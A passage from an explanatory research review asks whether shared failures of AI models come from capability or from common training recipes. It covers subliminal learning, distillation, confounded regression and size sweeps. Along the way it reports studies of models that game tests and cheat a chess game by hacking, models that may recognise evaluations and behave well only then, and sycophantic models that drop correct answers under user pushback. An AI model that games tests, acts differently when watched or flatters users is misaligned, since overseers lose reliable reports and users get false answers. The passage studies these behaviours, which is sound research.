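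Cloud and colleagues found this when the teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when a GPT-4.1 teacher trained a Qwen student. Their explanation is that the trait slightly changes which numbers the teacher chooses. A student with the same starting weights can most easily match those choices by changing its weights in the direction that gave the teacher the trait. In a model with different weights, the same numbers may have no connection with owls.

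Later work broadly supports this. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) compares a trait to a fixed list of numbers added to a model's internal calculations. Adding the list for a trait made a model better at predicting text from a teacher model with that trait. This worked most reliably when the text and the list came from the same model.

Dubiński and colleagues showed that more worrying traits can pass in the same way. They altered a Qwen model so that it always tried to cheat in a chess game that it could win only by hacking. They then trained a second copy of the original model on 100,000 lists of numbers from the altered one, the teacher, using the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token as well as the numbers themselves. This copy tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model. Copies trained on numbers from an ordinary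 teacher cheated no more than the original.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested whether the base models have to match. It used small Pythia models, which come in several versions trained from different starting weights or on the same text in a different order. The table gives the share of students that named the teacher's favourite animal with a higher probability than any comparison student did, and the typical increase among those students.

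| Teacher and student | Students above all comparisons | Median increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and Olmo models | 14% | 2.5 |

The effect can therefore occur without a shared base model, but it is much weaker. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a similar gap in larger models. Qwen2.5-7B, instructed to love cats, wrote a million lists of numbers. After training on these lists, a student from the same Qwen model named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, while a Llama student did so in only a few percent.

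Researchers disagree about how much this matters outside the laboratory. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found the effect only when they trained the student with LoRA, and not when they trained all of its weights. LoRA uses fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The effect also mostly disappeared when the student's instructions in the test differed from those in training. However, Tang and colleagues found the effect in a small Pythia model after training all of its weights.

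Real distillation uses ordinary writing rather than lists of numbers, and writing may carry traits to a wider range of models. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites a study in which natural-language text passed traits between model families. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) finds that even faithful paraphrases can carry a preference for an animal. However, only two of the five preferences passed strongly, and the teacher and student were the same model.

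If B and C each trained their own base model, subliminal learning is probably a minor reason for their models' shared failures. C's model is more likely to have copied cheating that was visible in B's answers. Subliminal learning matters more when a company builds on an openly released model and then trains on answers from another version of that model. Filtering those answers for cheating might not prevent the company's model from picking up the tendency to cheat.

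### Why distillation is the hardest ingredient to separate

A developer usually distils a stronger model to make its own more capable. If the teacher has a bad habit, the student may learn both the habit and the capability from the same answers. Suppose developer C trains its model on a million coding solutions from developer B's model. C's model reaches the capability tier of B's and begins to game tests. Anyone who looks only at scores and failures will see that the model started cheating as it became more capable.

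Both can pass from one model to another, even through unrelated data. Dubiński and colleagues trained one copy of a Qwen model to count letters, then trained another copy on the first one's answers to unrelated requests. The second copy's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27% to 60%. An Nvidia model trained on answers from a letter-counting model didn't improve, although it learned the task well when the researchers trained it on the task directly.

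Distillation, like web text, human feedback and automatic checks, can affect both capability and failures, but it also makes models less independent as evidence. If developer C trained its model on the outputs of developer B's, a failure the two share should count as roughly one observation, and a third model trained on the outputs of either adds little more. Researchers therefore need to know which models were trained on the outputs of which others, but developers have good reason to hide this when the original model's terms forbid distillation.

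Changing the teacher's answers can separate the two effects. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples, their student model kept the benefits of distillation without the cheating. Few outsiders could do this for a leading model, since they would need its training data and the means to retrain it.

### Where recipes differ

Developers also make different choices, so researchers can compare their models. If a shared ingredient causes a failure, models trained with less of it should show the failure less often.

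Developers differ in who or what judges their models' answers. Anthropic uses a published constitution to train its Claude models. OpenAI has published a Model Spec on how its models should behave and whose instructions take priority when they conflict. DeepSeek-V4 was trained with little human annotation, and Olmo 3's reasoning version was trained with no human rankings. Shapira and colleagues argue that feedback from explicit rules or other models could avoid the biases of human raters. If those biases cause sycophancy, models trained less on human ratings should be less sycophantic.

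Lineage complicates this test because the large model whose answers Olmo 3 learned to prefer may have gone through RLHF itself. If so, Olmo 3 could have inherited the raters' preferences without the Allen Institute using any raters. A constitution or specification also describes what a developer wants, not which tasks it used in reinforcement learning or how often a fake solution earned the reward, so two developers with very different documents could still use the same flawed coding tasks.

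Differences in how developers handle cheating during training are more useful for explaining B's and C's failures. Alibaba blocked the commands that its agent used to fetch answers. *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* proposes repairing a task's loophole as soon as a model exploits it, without penalising the attempt that revealed it. Other developers might penalise cheating, remove it from the teacher's answers, or tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable. If training causes test gaming, equally capable models trained in these different ways should game tests at different rates.

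The experiments above suggest that 190 bad examples or one sentence in a prompt can make a large difference, but developers seldom publish such details for their best models. Two recipes with similar public descriptions may therefore differ in an important detail, while two with different descriptions may use the same faulty checker.

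## Why can regression on existing models not separate the two?

Outsiders know little about how most leading models are trained, but they can collect data on hundreds of existing models. They could record each model's capability, what its developer has disclosed about training, and how often it fails, then use regression to estimate how much capability and training each contribute to failure. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) calls this the observational approach. It costs far less than training new models, but it can identify causes only under assumptions that the data alone can't test.

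### What causes what

A causal diagram has an arrow from each cause to its effect. Here, arrows run from published methods and market pressure to the training recipe, because developers read the same papers and compete for the same customers. Another arrow runs from the recipe to capability. The recipe also has an arrow directly to failures, because loose tests used in training can reward a fake solution whatever else the training does. The last arrow runs from capability to failures, because a model has to find a flaw in a test before it can exploit it.

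The training recipe therefore affects failures both directly and by changing capability. Suppose reasoning RL with loose tests adds 4 percentage points to a model's rate of gaming by rewarding fakes, and another 2 points by making the model more capable. A regression that doesn't control for capability would give an effect of 6 points, while one that does would give 4. Both estimates are correct, but they predict the results of different changes. If A drops the step and accepts a weaker model, gaming should fall by 6 points. If A also makes up the lost capability with other training that doesn't reward fakes, gaming should fall by only 4.

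Holding capability fixed can also create a new error. Models with equal scores and different recipes must differ in something else that raises scores. E's model, for example, was trained without the suspect step but scores as well as B's, partly because people wrote more of its training examples. If those examples also make a model more honest, anyone comparing the two models will attribute to the step a difference that the examples caused.

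To estimate the effect of capability, we have to hold the recipe fixed, because it is a confounder. But it is hard to say what would raise capability without changing the recipe. König and colleagues define a treatment as a change to the recipe, such as adding a source of data. A developer can raise capability with more parameters, more text, more reasoning RL or a stronger teacher, and each of these could change the rate of gaming by a different amount. The effect of capability on gaming therefore has no single value unless we specify how capability is raised.

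### Leaving the recipe out

Suppose a researcher compares pairs of models, and measures both capability and recipe overlap in standard deviations. In truth, the similarity of two models' failures rises by 0.02 for each unit of capability and by 0.06 for each unit of recipe overlap. More capable pairs also have more similar recipes, so overlap rises by 0.8 for each unit of capability. The researcher has no data on recipes and runs the regression on capability alone:

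reported effect of capability = 0.02 + (0.06 × 0.8) = 0.068

The result is more than three times the true effect. Statisticians call the extra 0.048 omitted-variable bias. Collecting more models would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't reduce the bias. Kim and colleagues' regression on the Helm data may have this bias.

Changes over time can produce the same bias. König and colleagues point out that newer models need much less computation to reach a given score. Architectures and training data have both changed over the same period, and there is evidence that developers increasingly choose data to suit benchmark tasks. A regression that includes architecture but not data would attribute the gains from both to architecture.

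Giving each developer its own term in the regression partly solves this, because the term absorbs anything that developer does the same way every time. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) uses such terms to explain scores on a benchmark. It attributes 14% to 34% of the variation in performance to differences between developers, and 3% to 10% to progress shared by all developers. This supports the view that recipe affects capability. But developer terms miss whatever a developer changes between releases. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero would share a term, although R1-Zero cheated far more often in Thaman's tests.

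### When capability and recipe rise together

If the researcher could get good data on recipes, including them in the regression would remove the bias. But if capability and recipe overlap are closely correlated, few cases would have one high and the other low. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty of an estimate, would then grow by a factor of 1 / √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between capability and recipe overlap.

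| Correlation | Standard error multiplied by | Observations needed to compensate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.2 | 1.3 times as many |
| 0.80 | 1.7 | 2.8 times as many |
| 0.95 | 3.2 | 10 times as many |
| 0.99 | 7.1 | 50 times as many |

Suppose each effect would have a standard error of 0.02 if capability and recipe overlap were uncorrelated. At a correlation of 0.95, the standard error rises to 0.064. Even if the estimates are exactly right, the 95% interval runs from −0.11 to 0.15 for capability and from −0.07 to 0.19 for recipe overlap, so either effect could be zero. The estimate of their sum is much more precise, at 0.08 with an interval from 0.04 to 0.12. The data can therefore show that capability and recipe overlap together make failures more alike, but not how much each contributes.

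The table below illustrates the same problem with invented numbers. It sorts 40 models by whether they are capable and whether they went through the suspect training step, and gives the rate of gaming that each of three explanations predicts for each group.

| | Weak, no step | Weak, step | Capable, no step | Capable, step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of models | 19 | 1 | 1 | 19 |
| Capability alone causes gaming | 0% | 0% | 12% | 12% |
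| The step alone causes gaming | 0% | 12% | 0% | 12% |
| Gaming needs both | 0% | 0% | 0% | 12% |

All three explanations fit 38 of the 40 models perfectly, so the choice between them depends on the other two, D's weak model and E's capable one. If either has an unrelated quirk, the conclusion could be wrong. Without D and E, a regression might still give an answer by assuming a formula for how the two causes combine and extending it to models nobody has built.

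Regression requires cases in every group, a condition König and colleagues call positivity. This condition becomes harder to meet as researchers control for more of the recipe, because each new feature splits the models into smaller groups. The proportions of sources in the pretraining data can alone amount to thousands of numbers, but few training runs are fully documented. Researchers therefore leave out most of the recipe, which brings back omitted-variable bias.

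### Twenty models are not 190 independent observations

Studies of shared failures usually compare pairs of models. Twenty models make 190 pairs, but each model appears in 19 of them, so one odd model affects a tenth of the data. If the 20 models come from five developers with four models each, 160 of the pairs match models from different developers, but these represent only ten pairings of developers. Ordinary regression treats all 190 pairs as independent, so its standard errors are much too small.

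Yang and Chen (2026) show in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* how much the method of calculating uncertainty can matter. They used LoRA to fine-tune 20 versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, which differed in training data, the size (rank) of the LoRA addition, number of training steps and random seed. They measured how strongly the two versions' right and wrong answers correlated in each of the 190 pairs, then regressed these correlations on the differences in training.

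They estimated uncertainty in several ways. To see how much the result depends on the choice of questions, they resampled the questions 2,000 times, each time drawing a new set at random from the originals, with some repeated and some left out, and recalculating everything. They also shuffled the training settings among the 20 models and counted how often an association at least as strong appeared by chance.

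| Difference in training | Change in correlation | 95% interval from resampling questions | Shuffles with as strong an association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same data | +0.010 | 0.009 to 0.011 | 0.05% |
| Different LoRA rank | −0.022 | −0.024 to −0.020 | 0.05% |
| 1,500 steps apart | +0.003 | 0.001 to 0.005 | 57% |

If we treat only the questions as a sample, the number of steps has a small but definite effect. But shuffling shows that an association this strong could easily arise by chance with only 20 models. The narrow interval applies to these particular models on similar questions. Predicting how other models will behave requires treating the models as a sample too.

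A researcher who wants to generalise to other developers should resample whole developers, keeping or dropping all of a developer's models together. With five developers, each one is missing from about a third of the resamples. If the result depends on one developer, the estimates will vary widely, as they should. But five developers are too few for this method to work well, and resampling them can't show how a sixth might differ from them all.

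The effective sample can be much smaller than the number of models. If 20 models come from five developers with four models each, and results from the same developer correlate at 0.6, then for a simple average the sample is equivalent to 20 / (1 + 3 × 0.6), or about seven, independent models. Even this figure assumes that results from different developers are independent. Kuai and colleagues cite evidence that a student model's outputs often keep identifiable traces of its teacher, so distillation can link models from different developers too.

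### Galton's problem

Anthropologists have known about this problem since 1889, when Francis Galton raised it about comparisons between societies. If ten neighbouring societies share a marriage custom and a rule of inheritance, they may have inherited both from a common ancestor or copied them from one another. In that case, they count as closer to one example than ten when we test whether the two practices depend on each other. The same problem affects comparisons of languages and species.

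Macklin-Cordes and Round (2022), in *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help*, describe two responses. Linguists have mostly tried to choose independent languages, for example by taking only one from each family. This discards most of the data and may leave a sample too small for statistics, and some of the chosen languages may still share distant ancestors. Applied to language models, this approach would leave one model per independent lineage, which might mean only a handful among the most capable models. Biologists instead adjusted their statistics to account for relatedness between species. They use a family tree to estimate how similar two species should be because of their shared history, then look for associations beyond that.

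Jäger (2026), in *Computational Typology*, gives an example of how much this can change a result. Across 1,182 languages, those with more speakers tend to have more distinct sounds (correlation 0.39, 95% interval 0.34 to 0.44). This looks like strong evidence that larger populations develop richer sound systems.

Jäger then used a tree of languages built from basic vocabulary. His model lets population size and the number of sounds drift along the branches, so languages with a recent common ancestor should be more alike than distant relatives. It separately estimates whether branches on which the population grew also tended to gain sounds, and whether language families with more speakers have more sounds. The correlation was −0.04 along the branches, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.02, and 0.58 between families. Jäger concludes that population size doesn't directly affect the number of sounds,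 and that geography and historical accidents probably explain the difference between families.

The correction doesn't remove every association. Jäger also tested whether languages that use prefixes tend to have prepositions, while those that use suffixes tend to have postpositions. They did, with a correlation of 0.73 between families and 0.35 along the branches.

A similar analysis of language models could test whether gaming tends to increase on the branches where capability increases. If it didn't, a correlation between capability and gaming across developers would resemble Jäger's correlation between families, and a common cause would be a better explanation. If it did, the cause would still be unclear, because developers usually change the recipe to raise capability. Using a family tree avoids counting related models as independent, but it can't separate the effects of capability and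 the recipe if they change together on every branch.

Jäger's tree also leaves out borrowing between languages. Distillation between developers is a form of borrowing. A model that starts from one developer's weights and learns from another's outputs has two parents, which a simple tree cannot represent.

### Can a model's outputs reveal its ancestry?

Using a family tree requires knowing it, and developers often don't disclose their models' lineage. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, tried to reconstruct it from outputs. They gave 111 open and 45 closed models short pieces of text cut off partway through, and recorded the first four characters that each model added. With 128 pieces of text and 32 attempts at each, they could estimate how often each model chose each continuation. They then applied a formula from genetics:

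similarity = sum of (p₁ × p₂) / √(sum of p₁² × sum of p₂²)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the first and second model give a particular continuation of a text, and the sums cover every continuation of every text. Similarity is 1 if the two models' probabilities are identical and 0 if the models never give the same continuation. The distance between two models is the negative logarithm of their similarity, and a standard program from biology turns the distances into a tree.

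The method correctly reconstructed the known descent of five models from Mistral 7B when it used mathematical text. When it used computer code, it found the right branches but put the root in the wrong place. In larger trees, it mostly grouped models into their known families.

The method has several limits as a way to correct for lineage. The program places every model at the tip of a branch, although some models in the sample are ancestors of others. Chat services add their own text to a prompt, which changes the answer, and when Yax and colleagues compared a direct copy of Mistral 7B with the chat version, the two didn't look close. The method also can't tell shared ancestry from shared data. It put the OPT and Pythia models near one of the Falcon models, which Yax and colleagues attribute to overlapping web text. On code, Claude 3 models looked similar to Google's Gemini models. Yax and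 colleagues suggest similar training data or data generated by another model as the reason, but had no records to check.

The distances also contain information about capability, since they predicted about half of the variation in benchmark scores, even for families that Yax and colleagues left out when fitting the predictions. A regression that controls for lineage with these distances would therefore also remove some of the effect of capability. A later method, *LLM DNA* (2025), also builds a tree from models' behaviour. The tree uses no dates but generally follows the order of release from 2023 to 2025, so the measure mixes ancestry with everything else that changed over those years.

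Using PhyloLM to predict shared failures is also somewhat circular. PhyloLM measures whether two models write the same things, and a study of shared failures measures whether they give the same wrong answers. If one predicts the other, both may reflect a general similarity in the models' outputs, whatever caused it.

### Capability is more than one number

Controlling for capability in a regression requires measuring it, usually with one overall score. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the research group Epoch AI, examines how much such a score leaves out. It uses principal component analysis, which finds weighted sums of benchmark scores that capture as much of the variation between models as possible. The largest component, which Epoch AI calls general capability, gave positive weight to every benchmark listed and captured about half the variation.

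The next component was high for models that do well at using computers and at office tasks but relatively badly at video and very hard mathematics. The five highest models were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest, including GPT-5, were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness". The evidence for it is fairly weak, because it was only just larger than components found in random data and Epoch AI had to estimate some missing scores. But the component matches Anthropic's apparent focus on agentic coding.

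This matters because B's and C's failures occur in agentic coding. If two models have equal general scores but one is more "Claude-like", a regression will treat them as equally capable even though that one is better at agentic coding. Any difference in gaming will then appear to come from the developer's recipe, although greater coding skill may have caused it.

Measuring coding ability directly helps, but models matched on coding could still differ considerably in other skills. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) compares coding and scientific reasoning scores for 34 models from 10 developers. The two scores correlate at 0.72 overall, but a 10-point gain in coding goes with a gain of 11.5 points in reasoning for Google's models and only 2.3 for DeepSeek's.

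Epoch AI offers two explanations for why a general component exists. In what it calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability improves performance on every task. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on coding didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

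If the contingent explanation is right, a high general score is partly a sign that a developer followed the same broad strategy as its competitors. Controlling for the score would therefore also control for part of the training recipe. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) raises a related doubt, finding that capability factors extracted from benchmark scores look like proxies for model size.

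Published scores are also noisy. On one public leaderboard, Yang and Chen found that 391 of 394 gaps between neighbouring models were too small to distinguish from chance. A developer may also test several versions privately and publish the best. Meta tested 27 versions before one Llama 4 release. If random error affected each version's score independently, the best of 27 would on average be too high by about two standard deviations of that error. Two models with equal published scores may therefore differ in capability.

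### What regression can still do

Regression is still useful if researchers state their assumptions. To interpret an estimate causally, they have to assume that no unmeasured cause affects both the feature they are studying and the failures, that the data include models with every relevant combination of capability and recipe, and that one model's training doesn't affect another's results. Distillation makes the last assumption doubtful. Even a correct estimate is an average over many families, and the feature may have a different effect in A's recipe.

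Researchers can also calculate how much an unmeasured recipe variable would have to matter to change their conclusion. In the earlier example, the regression on capability alone gave an estimate of 0.068. The true effect of capability is 0.068 minus the product of two unknowns: how much recipe overlap rises with capability, and how much recipe overlap adds to similarity.

| Similarity added per unit of overlap | Overlap rises by 0.2 | Overlap rises by 0.5 | Overlap rises by 0.8 |
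|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.064 | 0.058 | 0.052 |
| 0.06 | 0.056 | 0.038 | 0.020 |
| 0.10 | 0.048 | 0.018 | −0.012 |

Each entry gives the true effect of capability under those assumptions. If overlap rises by 0.8, each unit of overlap would have to add at least 0.085 to explain the whole result. Researchers can judge whether this is plausible by comparing it with the effects of recipe features they have measured, such as shared architecture. The table doesn't include sampling error, which would widen the range.

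Yang and Chen use the same approach for leaderboards. They don't know how many versions a developer tested privately or how similar those versions were, so they calculate how many a published lead could survive at each level of similarity. On their simplest calculation, the lead of one top-ranked model would survive 27 privately tested versions only if the versions' scores correlated at 0.69 or more. This shows readers which assumption the claim depends on, though not what the developer did.

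Some extreme claims fail even without a precise estimate. Tieman and Markou's result is evidence against the claim that capability alone determines how alike two models' failures are, although imperfect measurement of capability could explain part of the result. The developer alone cannot determine how often a model cheats, because DeepSeek's two models cheat at very different rates.

Claims between these extremes are much harder to rule out. In the table, the effect of capability ranges from slightly negative to nearly the full reported value. Choosing among these values would require knowing how much B's and C's recipes overlap with A's.

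## What do size sweeps within one model family show?

In a size sweep, researchers run one test on models of increasing size from the same family. The training data and methods change little from one size to the next, so researchers can see the effect of size even if the developer keeps them secret. They can then repeat the sweep in other families to see whether size has the same effect when the training differs.

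If the large models in each of families X, Y and Z game tests more often than the small ones, that supports the capability explanation. If gaming rises with size in X but falls in Y, the effect of size depends on the training recipe, and A can't infer much from its own model being large.

Agreement between families is stronger evidence when more families are tested. If each family's failure rate were equally likely to rise or fall with size, two families would agree half the time by chance, four would all agree one time in eight, and six one time in 32. Even if every family agreed, they might all share a training step that makes failures grow with size. The sweep would then show that larger models fail more under current training methods, but E's model, which was trained without that step, could still be an exception.

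### Sweeping pairs of models

A size sweep of failure rates within one family can't show whether different families fail on the same tasks. To find that out, we have to compare models from two families at each size and see whether the large models are more alike in their failures than the small ones. For example, if each family's small model fails 40 of 100 tasks and its large model fails 20, the two families' sweeps look identical whether or not their models fail on the same tasks.

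| Pair | Tasks both fail | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Small X and small Y | 28 | 0.50 |
| Large X and large Y, if they converge | 16 | 0.75 |
| Large X and large Y, if they diverge | 4 | 0 |

If the large models fail together on 16 tasks, the families have become more alike with size. If they fail together on only 4, the number expected by chance, both families have improved by the same amount and their remaining failures are unrelated.

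The sweep should also include mixed pairs, such as small X with large Y, to test whether models fail alike because both are capable or only because they are equally capable. Equal capability is a plausible explanation, since Kim and colleagues found that models of similar size shared more wrong answers. Scores for mixed pairs need careful interpretation because error consistency can't exceed 0.55 when one model fails 40 tasks and the other fails 20.

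Alnemari, Qureshi and Begrazadah (2026), in *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime*, did something close to this with small image classifiers. They trained two designs, ScaleCNN and MobileNetV2, at 18 sizes in total on the same 50,000 images. They scored each pair of models as Wu and colleagues did, by the share of the pair's failures that both models had. The smallest and largest ScaleCNN models, which differ more than 200-fold in size, scored 0.35. The largest ScaleCNN and a MobileNetV2 about twice its size scored 0.57. Alnemari and colleagues conclude that size shapes errors more than design does.

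Much of that gap arises because the smallest ScaleCNN makes so many more mistakes than the largest that their score couldn't exceed 0.42, while the limit for the other pair is 0.82. When each score is rescaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is the highest score possible for that pair, the two pairs are about equally alike, at 0.65 and 0.62. Both designs were trained on the same images, so the experiment can't show the effect of training families on different data.

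Language-model families do differ in data, and family seems to matter more among them. *CritICL* (2026) compares how common different kinds of failure are in small and large models. The ranking for small Qwen models, taken together, correlated at 0.91 with the ranking for a large Qwen model, and the correlation was 0.88 for Llama. Correlations between families were substantially weaker. However, the rankings only cover kinds of failure, so two models with the same ranking can still fail on different tasks.

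Goel and colleagues' accuracy bands come closest to a pairwise size sweep of language models, but a model can reach a higher band through a better training recipe as well as greater size.

### Do larger models recognise tests more easily?

A model that can tell a test from real use could behave well only when someone is testing it. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, September 2025) reported that this ability, known as evaluation awareness, follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in model size multiplies it by the same factor. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, June 2026) tested other models and found no such law.

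Both studies used a linear probe, a method for finding a distinction inside a model's calculations. The researchers started with 203 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair labelled as a test and the other as real use. At each layer, they calculated the direction from one label to the other, much as Anand and colleagues did for writing style. They then tested how well this direction separated 400 other prompts. The score, AUROC, is the chance that the probe ranks a random prompt from one group above a random prompt from the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

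| | Chaudhary and colleagues | Manek |
|---|---|---|
| Families (number of sizes) | Gemma 3 (5), Phi-3 (2), Llama 3.1 (2), GPT-OSS (1) | Qwen 2.5 (6), Gemma 2 (3), Llama 3.2 (2) |
| Parameters | 0.27 to 70 billion | 0.5 to 32 billion |
| Family left out | Qwen 2.5 | none |
| Measure | distance of the best layer's AUROC from 0.5 | AUROC of the best layer, and accuracy when asked directly |
| Result | rises with size | no consistent trend |

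Chaudhary and colleagues count 15 models but list only ten in the four families they kept, so the total may include Qwen models. Only Gemma 3 has more than two sizes, and they describe its largest model as an outlier. The trend therefore depends heavily on comparisons between families, which differ in training recipe as well as size.

The paper left out Qwen 2.5 because its results looked anomalous and earlier work suggested that Qwen models had seen some test material in training. The appendix shows that awareness didn't rise with size in that family. Unless contamination caused this, leaving Qwen out made the effect of size look more uniform than it is.

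Manek checked for contamination in two ways. Given the first 60% of a test question, none of the 11 models came close to reproducing the rest. Every model also predicted the text of the questions less well than it predicted similar text. Both results are evidence against memorisation, although the models' training data may still have included a lot of text about AI evaluations.

| Family | Billions of parameters | AUROC | Accuracy when asked |
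|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32 | 0.71, 0.79, 0.79, 0.69, 0.75, 0.73 | 56%, 49%, 48%, 59%, 62%, 59% |
| Gemma 2 | 2, 9, 27 | 0.76, 0.66, 0.59 | 77%, 61%, 51% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1, 3 | 0.87, 0.69 | 51%, 52% |

With 400 prompts, an AUROC near 0.7 has a margin of error of about 0.05, so some of the ups and downs in Qwen could be noise. The fall in Gemma 2 is too large to be noise, and it also appears in the models' direct answers.

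The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Qwen 2.5 is the only family both tested, and neither found a steady rise in it. Otherwise, they tested different generations, and awareness could rise with size in Gemma 3 but fall in Gemma 2 if Google changed its training recipe between them. The studies also use different measures. A layer that separated the prompts well but ranked them backwards, with an AUROC of 0.2, would count as strong under Chaudhary and colleagues' measure, but Manek's could miss it. The later results are enough to reject a law that holds in every family, but they don't show which part of the recipe causes the differences between families.

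Neither study tested whether models behave differently when they detect a test. A high probe score also doesn't mean a model can use the information. The smallest Llama had the highest score of all, 0.87, but did no better than chance when asked directly, and only 60% of its replies were usable. In the two largest Qwen models, the probe worked best in the first few layers. Manek suggests that larger models may represent the distinction earlier, but a probe on such early layers may also be detecting the wording of the prompts.

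### Giving in to users

In 2022, Perez and colleagues reported in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's views back to them. Several more recent sweeps have used factual questions with correct answers, and in most of them, larger models were less likely to give in to a user who was wrong.

In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) tested eight models on trivia questions. After each answer, the user pushed back by expressing doubt, citing an authority, sounding upset or mentioning what other people thought.

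| Model | Dropped a correct answer for a wrong one | Replaced a wrong answer with the correct one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 17.9% | 3.6% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 31.0% | 7.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 23.7% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.3% | 19.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 15.1% | 22.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 34.6% | 9.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.2% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.9% | 33.3% |

Aamir and Bin Adil predicted that, at every model size, pushback would turn correct answers wrong at a higher rate than it corrected wrong ones. That was true of the small models, but by 7 or 8 billion parameters the two rates were about equal in both families. The correction rates are less certain, because each comes from at most 224 exchanges. Also, a looser first check had marked these questions as answered correctly, so the "wrong" answers may not be typical mistakes.

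The Qwen2.5 models gave in more often to simple doubt, while Llama 3.1 8B gave in more often to an upset user. Qwen2.5 7B gave in only to doubt on 49 questions and only to an upset user on 15. The counts were 33 and 10 for Qwen2.5 14B, and 19 and 45 for Llama 3.1 8B. Since the 7B and 8B models are nearly the same size, their opposite weaknesses suggest that the difference comes from how they were trained.

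*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) finds that larger models are less sycophantic in the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. Sweeps that include base models complicate what otherwise looks like good evidence that capability reduces sycophancy.

In *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026) tested 56 models from six families, including base and post-trained versions. In their account, a model gives in when pressure from the user outweighs its initial preference for the true answer. Larger post-trained models gave in less often, but size made no clear difference among base models. The initial preference for the true answer grew with size in both groups, but 2.7 times as much in post-trained models. Below 7 billion parameters, post-training sometimes made models much easier to sway.

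*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result with larger models. A base Llama with 70 billion parameters held its answers less firmly than a post-trained Llama with 8 billion, as did a base Qwen with 72 billion compared with a post-trained Qwen with 7 billion.

Larger models from different developers may therefore resist pressure better partly because all of those developers post-train their models. Both size and post-training seem to matter, but if a sweep included only post-trained models, the whole trend would look like an effect of size.

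### Majorities, dissent and moral dilemmas

Resisting one user is different from resisting a crowd. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, showed models a list of other agents' opinions and asked them to choose a side. They tested 100 pairs of opinions, from gun control against gun rights to cats against dogs, and fitted the answers to this formula:

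chance of choosing A = ½ × [1 + tanh(β × (m + h))]

Here m is the share of agents that support A minus the share that support B, h is the model's own bias towards A, and β is how strongly the model follows the majority. The function tanh converts any number to a value between −1 and 1. If 75% of the agents support A, m is 0.5, and a model with no bias chooses A 73% of the time when β is 1 and 88% of the time when β is 2.

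The researchers compared a larger and a smaller model in Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Qwen2.5. In all three families, the larger model had a higher β for most opinion pairs, but the effect was strong only in Qwen2.5. This is weak support for the capability explanation, because there were only two sizes per family and Alibaba made two of the three families. The models' own biases were slightly stronger in the larger Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models but much weaker in the larger Qwen2.5 model. Models from the same family tended to share biases more than models from different developers did.

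In *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices*, Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues (2026) measured similarity between models more directly. They had 16 models interpret 15 invented psychotherapy cases, 30 times each. They defined a model's dissent score as 1 minus the average similarity between its text and the other models' texts. If greater capability makes models converge, the larger model in each family should have a lower dissent score.

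| Smaller and larger model | Which dissented more | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 | smaller | 0.0070 |
| Ministral 14B and Mistral Large | smaller | 0.0120 |
| Gemma 4 26B and 31B | larger | 0.0024 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro | larger | 0.0061 |

The direction of the difference depended on the family, which counts against a general effect of size. However, the two Gemma models are nearly the same size, and the comparison group included small models as well as large ones. The 95% intervals excluded zero for every pair, but Vega-Barbas and colleagues calculated them by resampling runs, not models, so they are weak evidence about other pairs. The cases had no single correct interpretation, so dissent wasn't a failure.

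*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) included model family in its statistical analysis. The study gave 75 model configurations dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare, and measured how much weight each gave to nine factors, such as age and the number of people. The distance between a model's weights and the average human's fell by about 21% for each tenfold increase in model size.

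To check that differences between families didn't explain this, Takemoto treated family as a random effect, giving each family its own starting level and slope. On a logarithmic scale, the estimated average slope was −0.12 and the standard deviation between families was only 0.017, so nearly every family should have a negative slope.

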